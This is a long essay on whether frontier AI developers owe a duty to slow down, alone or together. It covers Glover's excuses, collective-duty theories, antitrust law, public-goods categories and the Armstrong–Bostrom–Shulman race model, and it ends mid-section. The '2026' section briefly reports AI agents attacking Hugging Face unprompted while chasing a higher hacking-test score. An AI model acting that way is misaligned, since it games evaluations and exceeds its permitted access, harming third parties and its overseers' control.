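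Glover separated this from another excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that he has made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the bandits on this ground. He proposed that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that part alone. On this principle, an investor who supplies 1% of a reckless developer's money can't excuse the investment by saying it is small.

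That doesn't answer the weapons scientist, because if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone else and make just as many weapons. Glover, who gave a lot of weight to outcomes, took this excuse more seriously, but he warned people to look for side effects before relying on it. For instance, a well-known scientist's refusal might encourage others to refuse.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weaker for AI developers than for the scientist. The laboratory has one job, and somebody else will take it if the scientist doesn't. But if one of five developers decides not to build a dangerous model, the other four build only the models they were already going to build, so there are four dangerous models instead of five.

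Suppose that each of the five models has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one doing so is about 9.6%. If one developer holds back and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 7.8%. The other developers may then hire its staff, win its customers and rent the computing power it no longer needs, which could make them move faster and take more risks. But this would cancel out the benefit of holding back only if the risk from each of the other four models rose by about a quarter, to 2.5%. That could happen, but a developer can't just assume it will.

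Delay can also help even if a rival will eventually build the same thing. If the leading developer is three months ahead and stops, the most dangerous capabilities may arrive up to three months later, which gives researchers more time to learn how to control them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One company can rarely cause that long a delay alone, but it can sometimes contribute part of it.

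The claim that one company's restraint changes nothing is particularly difficult for Amodei, because his company's strategy assumes that its conduct influences others. In his second essay, he calls this influence a "Race to the Top" and describes it as very strong. He could plausibly reply that other companies will copy cheap practices but not expensive delays. But then the excuse covers only the expensive delays, and a company would still have to take cheap precautions before others do.

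The excuse is valid in some cases. If a dozen companies have already published the weights of models that can do everything a new model can, the new model's developer protects nobody by withholding its weights. Frontier developers are probably rarely in this position, because few others can match their models.

Even when it's true that someone else would do the same thing anyway, that may not be a good enough excuse. A hired killer can't defend himself by showing that his client had another killer ready, although the victim would have died anyway. Someone who thinks the duty not to endanger others applies to each person individually will say the same of a developer. Glover considered a similar thought from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may let a lie come into the world, but not through him. One worry is that this thought can put a person's own innocence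 above other people's lives. The two don't conflict in the killer's case, because nobody dies as a result of his refusal. They would conflict only if refusing made matters worse.

### Losing the lead to someone less careful

Anthropic's main argument for conditional restraint is that a careful company would make matters worse by pausing alone, because a careless one would take the lead and the careful company would lose its influence over what happens next.

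The risk that a rival will take the lead justifies going ahead with a dangerous model only if the rival is close enough to do so and is less careful than the company now leading. Leading must also let the more careful company reduce the overall danger by more than its own models add to it. And there must be no better way to stop the rival, such as denying it chips.

The gap between companies limits how long a leader can safely pause, but it doesn't rule out pausing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei believes the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A company with a three-month lead could delay for six weeks and still be six weeks ahead. Anthropic's policy follows this logic by committing the company to delay while it has a significant lead. A company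 in fourth place has an even weaker case for rushing, because its pause wouldn't change who leads.

Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a reason for American companies to worry about slowing down together, but it gives any one of them little reason not to slow down alone. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic stopped entirely, OpenAI would still be six months ahead of China.

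The claim about carefulness is harder to test, and every developer can make it about the others. Altman made it about Google, and a group of OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic, partly to put more emphasis on safety. If no two of five developers are equally careful, four of them can truthfully say that at least one rival is less careful, and the fifth can sincerely believe it. All five could then go ahead for the sake of safety, and to an outsider the race would look the same as if none of them had cared about it.

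A developer is also badly placed to judge its own carefulness. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to regulate, and was preparing to go public when he proposed regulating it. Amodei may still be right about his rivals, but someone without a stake in the answer should check. Anthropic's policy already requires outside reviewers of some of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company.

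Amodei says that the Race to the Top works better for a company that leads, but that it works to some extent from behind as well. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as towards better safety practices, and that those practices are still woefully inadequate. Anthropic has sometimes made a stronger claim for leading. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei is right that a company has less influence from behind but still has some, that comment is an exaggeration.

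The argument is therefore strongest for a company that has a narrow lead, has independent evidence that its closest rival is much less careful, and can show what it does with its lead. It does not justify moving faster than the company must to stay ahead.

Even then, beating a careless rival does no good if a company's own model is likely enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei seems to accept this, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, a promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would realize in time that it should stop, or why it would then keep its word.

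### The cost of going first

The remaining argument is that it's unfair for one developer to take precautions while its rivals benefit without taking any. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A rival that did no monitoring could use that computing power to train a better model or charge lower prices.

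The duty not to endanger others still applies when rivals neglect it, though those who observe it have a real grievance. A haulage company that repairs its brakes may lose contracts to cheaper competitors that don't. It can fairly complain about them and about the government that fails to stop them, but it still must not send out lorries with bad brakes.

Fairness matters more when a precaution goes beyond making the developer's own products safe. If Anthropic pays for research that would help OpenAI secure its models, Anthropic is doing something closer to a rescue and can more reasonably ask OpenAI to contribute. Anthropic has promised that when a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

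A careful developer could also say that the expense would ruin it, which might be true of some small companies. But frontier developers have raised enormous sums, and Anthropic has already accepted some large costs alone. Zvi lists the ones Amodei has cited in the company's defence, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. If the worry is that a bankrupt company can't do safety research, this is again the argument about losing the lead, and it needs the same evidence about rivals.

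Conditional restraint seems better as an offer than as an excuse. If four developers promise to hold back provided the fifth does too, the fifth has a reason to agree, because refusing would mean losing the protection of everyone's precautions. If it refuses anyway, the four must either break their word or withdraw all 80 of their units, although the public would be safer with 80 units than with none. They could avoid this choice by making only part of their restraint conditional. For instance, each could supply 15 units whatever happens and another 5 if the fifth joins in.

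Anthropic's policy roughly follows this pattern. The company will take some precautions in any case, while others depend on its competitors. But the unconditional part may be too small. By the reasoning about brakes, it should include everything the company needs to do to make its own models acceptably safe, and Anthropic no longer promises that.

Someone who offers to hold back if others do should also want them to accept. Felstead (2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic's research institute argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and tied this to systems for verifying what other developers do. A company that says this and then opposes every such system would be using its rivals as an excuse not to slow down.

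### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, while trying to score higher on a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

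Employees published *Pacing the Frontier* later that month. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked for the government's help but didn't promise to slow down themselves. The AI Daily Brief noted that they signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a comment beside his signature, writing that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

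The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* combined unilateral and conditional steps. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He thought limits on the speed of progress would need coordination between companies in democratic countries, and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. He argued that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which is the main attraction of holding back together.

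Besides endorsing the essay, Altman announced that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So one company's unilateral step led its main rival to promise the same within days. The step required fairly little sacrifice, however, and Zvi says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

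Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Anyone who will hold back only if every country does could take these responses as permission to carry on.

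The companies nevertheless slowed down somewhat. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back. It now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, and trains its frontier models without live access to the internet. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and doesn't make them depend on what its rivals do.

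On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects are continuing during Anthropic's six-week training delay, which the company will extend if its safety and security measures aren't good enough by January.

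These pauses show that a company can hold back despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a company would do so if only the public benefited. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop and repair its systems after July. It also continued to prepare the original Astra for release.

Anthropic's delay is more informative. Its models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents, yet Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company delayed voluntarily, nine months after removing the promise to pause from its policy. A developer can evidently hold back alone even if it thinks promising to do so is unwise.

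But Anthropic's closest American rival had announced twelve days earlier that it was slowing down too, so the delay put less of Anthropic's lead at risk than it would have in the spring. Six weeks is also short enough that a company a few months ahead could expect to keep its lead. Nobody has yet seen what a frontier developer would do if its model needed another year of work and its rivals kept going.

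Zuckerberg answered Amodei that each developer has the responsibility and the incentive to slow down by itself. Taken literally, this would commit Meta to more than any of these policies would, because it makes no exception for careless rivals. If he is right about the incentive, holding back alone requires little sacrifice. Otherwise, Meta would have to hold back at a loss while its competitors pulled ahead, and he hasn't said that Meta would do this.

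## Whether rival companies and states can owe a duty together

No single company or state can slow down every frontier developer in the world, so if anyone has a duty to do that, several actors must have it together. Some philosophers deny that rivals can have such a duty, for the following reason:

1. Only agents can have duties.
2. An agent must be able to weigh reasons and make decisions.
3. The frontier developers and the governments that host them can't do this as a group.
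4. Therefore this group has no duty to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The agency objection, as philosophers call it, is that only agents can have duties, and rival developers and their governments do not together form an agent. The first claim is hard to deny. A tree that falls on a hiker does nothing wrong, because it can't decide where to fall. Björnsson (2019) notes in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* that many philosophers accept that a company or a state can be an agent. Anthropic's board, for example, can study the evidence about a model and order a delay. But nobody can decide for all the developers and their governments.

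In *Group Duties*, Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. The members of a combination have no goals or decision-making procedures in common. The members of a coalition share a goal and know that they share it. A collective also has a shared way of making decisions, and this sets it apart, as Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of the book. Collins thinks only collectives can have duties. The frontier developers are at most a coalition, and may be only a combination.

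Whether rivals can owe a duty together would hardly matter if one developer or state could prevent the catastrophe, since it could have the duty alone. But if none of them can prevent it alone, it may seem that nobody has a duty to prevent it, and everyone could die without anyone having failed to do what they should.

Björnsson describes a case in which a strong wind carries fifteen children out to sea on air mattresses. Three adults on the beach could each swim out and save one child, or any two of them could launch a lifeboat and save all fifteen. Each adult saves her own child and, out of prejudice, refuses to help the other twelve. No adult could have saved all the children by herself. She couldn't even have helped to save them all, because the other two would have refused to join her. Yet it seems obvious that the three adults should have saved all fifteen and are to blame for not doing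 so. If five developers all refuse to slow down, each can likewise say that it could not have brought about a joint slowdown.

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, agrees that unorganised groups can do things. A mob without a leader can storm the US Capitol, though no single rioter could. But she denies that such groups can make decisions. If every person alive decided to help stop climate change, there would be billions of decisions, each controlled by one person rather than by humanity as a group. People who persuade one another on an internet forum still make up their own minds. Collins thinks obligations exist to guide action, and a group that can't make decisions can't follow guidance.

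By this reasoning, if five developers paused on the same day, they would have made five decisions rather than one. But Collins limits her argument in that paper to very large groups, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon. Five companies and a few governments are much closer to being able to decide together, since they could set up a committee within weeks if they wanted to. Much of the disagreement is about what follows from their ability to do this.

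### Blame for failing to organise

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an unorganised group can be to blame for doing nothing. She imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One beats and strangles the smallest passenger while the other five watch, and the victim dies after five minutes. None of the five could have stopped the attack alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury. Held thought the five were to blame as a group. In cases where the right action is less clear, she thought a group could instead be to blame for not organising itself to decide what to do.

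AI is one of the less clear cases. The passengers can see the attack, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is coming and what would prevent it. So it would be hard to blame developers merely for not adopting a particular plan, but easier to blame them and their governments for having no way to choose one, especially as they have had years rather than five minutes. But a developer needs to know what to do before anything goes wrong, and it can't organise a group alone.

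In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins argues that individuals have duties to take steps towards forming a collective, which then has the duty to act. According to *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, she thinks the claim that an unorganised group has a duty should be taken to mean that each member must take steps that respond to what the others do, or express willingness to take them. For example, a developer could propose talks or say how long it would delay a model if its rivals did the same.

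A single company can take each of these steps on its own. The steps also require little sacrifice, since writing to four rivals is far less of a burden than delaying a model for six weeks. A developer that refused could hardly claim that the duty was too demanding.

Holly Lawford-Smith also favours duties to organise. She thinks it is useless to announce that "humanity" must stop climate change, because no particular person would know from this what to do. She admits that her view has an unwelcome consequence. After a disaster, she can say that individuals failed to signal to one another that they were willing to act, but not that the group could have avoided the suffering. The survivors of an AI catastrophe would presumably want to accuse the developers of something worse than failing to signal their willingness.

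She also concedes that people can do everything this duty requires and still fail to act together, for instance because they can't agree on who should lead. Sometimes they can act together without a leader if each responds well to what the others do. Soon after Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators, Altman made the same promise without anyone having to direct him. But this works best when everyone wants the same thing and has a similar, obvious part to play. A worldwide slowdown would need developers, inspectors, chip suppliers and governments to do very different things.

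### Duties without an organisation

Other philosophers think that people can have a duty together before they organise. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, uses a version of the fallen-tree example with two rescuers. Suppose each thinks, "I must lift if the other does." They might wait for each other until the trapped hiker dies. Neither would have broken her duty, because the other never lifted. In the same way, five developers that each have a policy of holding back if the others do could all race ahead without breaking it.

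Schwenkenbecher thinks that the rescuers should first ask what they can achieve together and then work out their own parts. She calls this we-reasoning. To see the difference it makes, suppose a developer and its rival must each decide whether to hold back, and the developer scores the outcomes from 0 to 10 by how good they would be for the world.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
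| Developer holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Developer goes ahead | 5 | 5 |

If the developer looks only for the best response to its rival, it should match the rival's choice to hold back or go ahead, which is no help if it doesn't know what that choice will be. If it we-reasons, it notices that the best result the two can reach is 10, concludes that its part is to hold back, and tries to get its rival to do the same.

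If the scores measured the company's profits, going ahead alone might be worth 12, and the company would then earn more by going ahead whatever its rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if both refused. Schwenkenbecher cites work in economics suggesting that we-reasoning can explain why people sometimes cooperate even in this situation. But a company could accept that it ought to cooperate and still prefer the higher profit from going ahead alone.

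On her account, people have a joint obligation if each has reason to believe that acting together is morally best, to consider doing so, and to work out her own part from what they should do together. They must also be able to succeed together, without an undue burden or a more important duty. The relevant evidence is what a conscientious person would have. Someone with good evidence that the others will refuse may go back to asking what she can do alone.

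Schwenkenbecher doesn't think people must wait for others to promise to act before doing their own part. She imagines two people in separate rooms who can't communicate. If both press a red button, they free a trapped person, but if only one does, the person will probably die. She thinks both should press. But they give up nothing by pressing, whereas a developer that stops training because it wrongly expects its rival to stop too could lose its lead to a less careful company. The example therefore supports starting with precautions that require little sacrifice more than it supports a long pause without any assurance that rivals will join.

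Bill Wringe goes further and holds that the group itself can have the duty. As Björnsson explains, Wringe thinks a group needs only the capacity to become an agent. Björnsson objects that an unorganised group has no beliefs of its own, and people who are blamelessly unaware of something normally have no duty to respond to it. Each developer may know about the danger from AI, but it doesn't follow that the group does. Björnsson thinks the group's duty must depend on its members, who have beliefs and can control what they do.

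Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* defines obligation for both one person and several. On this definition, one or more individuals have an obligation to do something if it is morally important and they would reliably do it, through their abilities rather than luck, if they all cared as much as morality demands. Suppose a teenager finds a cat stuck in a tree, and it takes two people to put up the ladder. If she is alone, she has no duty to get the cat down. If her friends are there but refuse to help, she still can't get it down, but she and her friends share a duty to do so because they would rescue the cat if they all cared enough.

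On this view, AI developers and governments already share a duty to slow down if enough concern for everyone at risk would lead the people who run them to do so, even if those people have never met. But people who cared enough might still disagree about whether a slowdown would make anyone safer. In another version of the beach case, the lifeboat looks leaky, and a parent who tries to launch it might lose the chance to save her own child. Björnsson thinks the adults then have no duty to save all fifteen, even if the boat would have held.

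Opponents of a joint pause often object that some developers might not comply, so careful developers might give up their lead and gain no safety in return. This objection is better than the agency objection, and it depends on evidence about AI rather than on what a group is. But it is much weaker against some other joint measures, such as sharing information about how thieves try to steal a model's weights.

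In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson add that people have an obligation together only if each can see the situation from the group's point of view and deliberate about what they ought to do together. AI developers can do this, as their leaders' public arguments about pacing show.

### A charge of circularity

Collins, Schwenkenbecher and Björnsson all explain a group's duty, or what people mean by it, through the duties of its members. Vuko Andrić warns in Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024) that such explanations can be circular. Suppose the developers have a duty to slow down together because each has a duty to work towards a joint slowdown. The explanation then needs a reason why each should work towards a joint slowdown rather than a joint acceleration. If the reason is that they have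 a duty to slow down together, the explanation assumes the duty it was supposed to explain.

One of three solutions Andrić considers is to call a joint slowdown morally important rather than a duty. But groups could do many important things that they aren't obliged to do, and calling something the *most* important thing to do is close to calling it a duty.

Another argument for a shared duty is that a slowdown would have the best results. That reasoning seems to make any heroic sacrifice a duty if it would have the best results, and it doesn't fit moral theories that put what is right before what is good.

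The last option is to say that the developers would have a duty to slow down if they were organised. Andrić doubts that this gives them a reason to organise. If I promise to paint your house, I will have a duty to paint it, but that is no reason to make the promise.

The charge weakens these theories more than it weakens the advice they give. A developer can have reason to organise simply because people may die and organising makes that less likely. Collins and Lawford-Smith base the duty on the good an organised group could do, so they don't need to assume that the group already has a duty. They still have to explain when the chance to do good creates a duty rather than just a reason, but anyone who thinks a passer-by must save a drowning child has to explain that too.

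### What to do tomorrow morning

These philosophers mostly had rescues, poverty and climate change in mind, but their views have fairly definite implications for AI. The table shows what each view seems to require of one developer and of one government that hosts developers.

| View | One developer | One government |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Call for a meeting to decide who should do what | Offer to host the meeting |
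| Collins and Lawford-Smith | Say what it would do if others joined in, and reply to their offers | Propose a body that can make decisions, and offer to be bound by them |
| Schwenkenbecher | Work out its part in the best joint plan, begin the affordable steps and urge rivals to do theirs | Do the same with other governments, and share evidence about the danger |
| Wringe | Help to coordinate the group, as its part of a duty the group already has | Do the same with other governments |
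| Björnsson | Do what a company that cared enough would do, including finding out who is willing | Do what a government that cared enough would do, including finding out what stops others from joining |

On all of these views, a developer should find out which rivals are willing to slow down, say what it would do itself, and help set up a way to decide. A government should do much the same with other governments, and should also help its own developers reach an agreement. Developers and governments can start on this without first settling what kind of thing a group is.

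The views differ when cooperation fails. Suppose one of five developers proposes a joint slowdown and the other four refuse. Collins can say that the first developer has done its duty to organise and the others have failed in theirs. Björnsson can add that all five shared a duty to slow down, and that the failure is the fault of those that didn't care enough.

The difference is greater if everyone makes it obvious from the start that they won't cooperate. Björnsson points out that nobody then has a duty to attempt something futile, so on a view based only on duties to organise, nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Developers could then escape their duty by being stubborn enough. Lawford-Smith could reply that each can still signal its willingness, which is usually easy. But if signalling is pointless, it is hard to see why failing to signal is their main wrong, so Björnsson's account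 explains this case better.

In a version of the beach case that matters more in practice, one adult is willing to launch the lifeboat and the other two refuse. The willing adult can't help to save all the children, so she has no duty to. But either of the others could, because she is ready to row with them. Björnsson concludes that each of those two has an individual duty to help. Likewise, if four of five developers are ready to slow down, the fifth can bring about the joint slowdown by agreeing to it. It then has an ordinary duty of its own, and the agency objection can't excuse it. Each credible offer to cooperate makes it harder for the remaining holdouts to claim that they can do nothing.

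### Whether the rivals are able to act together

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, asks whether a collective must be able to do something to be obliged to do it, and how anyone could find out what it is able to do. Collins proposes a test for unorganised groups. Such a group is able to do something if each member can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly achieve it, without depending on luck. Fifty philosophers throwing darts aren't able to hit fifty bull's-eyes, even if they once happen to. The group of all people who can touch their noses is able to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, though it almost certainly won't. Collins thinks it important not to call people unable when they are merely unwilling.

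Each of the five largest developers can delay its next model, but whether this would reliably slow progress at the frontier depends on everyone else. If a sixth company could catch up within a few months, the five would need a government or a supplier of computing power to stop it. A group that included that government or supplier might therefore be able to slow progress when the five developers alone couldn't.

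What the members know also matters. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, suggests that when deciding what groups owe, this should come before sorting them into kinds. Developers know much about one another's views on the danger, because their leaders have published them. They agree less about the remedy, as Zuckerberg's refusal to join a coordinated slowdown showed. Andrić quotes Schwenkenbecher's view that reasonable disagreement about the best plan can cancel a joint obligation if people can't resolve the disagreement. But the developers have much of the evidence that might resolve theirs, such as the results of their own safety tests, and Schwenkenbecher thinks people should share evidence that others need.

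Even developers that agree on a plan have to trust one another to follow it. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, a developer that compares expected results should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If inspectors raised its confidence from 40% to 60%, it should therefore switch to holding back, even though the rival may have intended to hold back all along.

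Rival states have acted together before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Companies and states also have secrets they don't want inspectors to see. An agreement to share safety research needs much less trust than an agreement to stop training.

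### Competition law and the industry's own bodies

American developers might break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they trusted one another. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever their benefits. They judge many others by their overall effect on competition. A promise by five competitors not to release better models for six months looks rather like a limit on output, though a court might treat it as a safety standard.

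The developers couldn't rely on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who said that competition was making them reckless would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they were delaying a dangerous product, not protecting their fees. But they would be taking a serious risk, because anyone who wins a private antitrust lawsuit can collect three times their losses.

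Safety agreements between rival companies warrant suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting that they had conspired. AI developers could similarly use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers or to avoid competing on safety.

A developer may still decide alone to slow down. Developers may also jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. If they want to make their own agreement, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, though a favourable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits. European Union law also forbids agreements that restrict competition. But it can exempt those that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are necessary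 and enough competition remains.

Conditional offers are legally risky. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated an invitation to a competitor to collude as unlawful even when the competitor didn't accept. A company that publicly offers to delay its next model if its rivals delay theirs is doing what it should on Collins's view, but it may attract an investigation. Putting the same proposal to the government as a draft law would be safer.

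The law was still unclear when OpenAI put its question to Congress in 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on such an agreement. In December 2024, the federal competition authorities had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less advice.

The industry's existing bodies don't solve the problem. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Forum can't order any of them to delay a model. Those six companies didn't include the developer now called SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

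At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a wider group of sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company was to set its own thresholds, so the companies made similar promises without creating a way to decide anything together.

A legal ban doesn't make a joint slowdown impossible, since companies can break the law. But few people would say that developers have a duty to break it before they have asked the government to change it. The developers therefore need the government's help, much as one rescuer at the fallen tree needs the other's. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would avoid the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. If the developers ask for such a law and the government ignores them, the government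 has failed in its part of the duty to organise. The developers must still take every precaution they lawfully can alone.

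## Whether one actor can cover for another when the danger comes from rivals

Four developers can cover for a fifth if a precaution does the same good whoever takes it. But much of the danger from AI comes from what each developer does with its own models, and a careful developer can't take precautions inside a rival's laboratory.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

A public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities, a best-shot rule under which only the largest contribution counts and a weakest-link rule under which only the smallest does.

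Deflecting an asteroid follows the best-shot rule, because once one country has pushed it off course, it doesn't matter that the others did nothing. Cutting emissions follows the sum rule, since only the total matters. A dike follows the weakest-link rule if each of five farmers maintains one stretch of it. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so the other four farmers can't keep their fields dry by raising theirs.

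People can therefore cover for one another completely under the best-shot rule, and as far as their means allow under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, they can do so only if they can work on someone else's stretch of the dike.

The economist Scott Barrett sorts the goods that countries provide for the whole world in a similar way in his book *Why Cooperate?*, summarised by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI. He adds a category called mutual restraint, for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Barrett thinks that countries needn't share the cost of these goods, but that agreements to provide them are hard to enforce. This makes it hard to cover for a defaulter, because the missing contribution is restraint rather than money.

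AI Impacts applied Barrett's categories to AI on the assumption that governments would lead its development. It classed the technical problem of making AI safe as a best-shot good, and preventing a race as a matter of mutual restraint. Companies lead development today, but the classification still makes sense. If one company discovers how to detect that a model is deceiving its users and publishes the method, its rivals don't need to discover it themselves. Each actor's spending on defences, such as software repairs and stocks of protective equipment against a pathogen, mostly adds to the total protection.

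Restraint in building dangerous models is closest to the weakest-link rule. The course provider AI Safety Fundamentals notes that harmful decisions by a single actor, even a well-intentioned one, may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

These categories overlap in practice. If a published safety method makes a model slower or more expensive to run, a developer may refuse to use it, which leaves everyone exposed even if all the other developers adopt it.

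### When four developers stop and the fifth goes on

Restraint doesn't follow the weakest-link rule exactly, because five reckless developers are more dangerous than one. Suppose that each of the five has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds its next model without restraint, and no chance if it stops. If all five go ahead and these chances are independent, the chance that every model turns out safe is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 41%.

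| Developers that stop | Chance of a catastrophe | Reduction from the latest one to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | |
| One | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| Two | 27.1% | 7.3 points |
| Three | 19.0% | 8.1 points |
| Four | 10.0% | 9.0 points |
| Five | 0% | 10.0 points |

Four developers remove about three-quarters of the danger by stopping. They can't remove the last 10% by making more of the same sacrifice, because they have already stopped. A developer that has supplied 20 units of precaution, by contrast, can increase that to 25.

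The table also shows that a developer's restraint does more good when others have already stopped, because there are fewer other ways for a catastrophe to happen. The fifth developer would reduce the danger by 10 points if it joined the other four, but by only 6.6 if it stopped alone.

The fifth may also react to the others' restraint. It might relax, since nobody is about to overtake it, or it might use the staff and computing power they free up to build something more dangerous. Their restraint backfires only if the fifth's reaction raises its risk above 41%, more than four times what it was. When a developer stops alone, a much smaller rise in its rivals' risk is enough to make stopping backfire, as the earlier example with 2% risks showed.

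These results assume that the risks are independent. If all five developers use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, their models might all fail together. In the extreme case, where either all the models are dangerous or none is, the five together carry a risk of only 10%. If four of them stopped, the total risk would still be 10%, and any increase in the fifth's risk would raise it.

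The example also treats the developers as equally dangerous, although the one that refuses to stop may well be the most reckless. If the fifth developer carries a 30% risk and the others 5% each, the total risk is about 43%, and it falls only to 30% when the four stop. Finally, the example assumes that the four do nothing useful with their models, such as finding weaknesses before the fifth developer's model can exploit them.

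### What race models add

A more careful analysis would work out how the fifth developer reacts instead of assuming it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) provides a simple model for this. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

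A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

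1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ.
3. It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous, so it loses ε/n.
4. It has no reason to change s when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

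The results change if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak. If every team knows every capability, the leader can see how close the second team is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when μ is 2.

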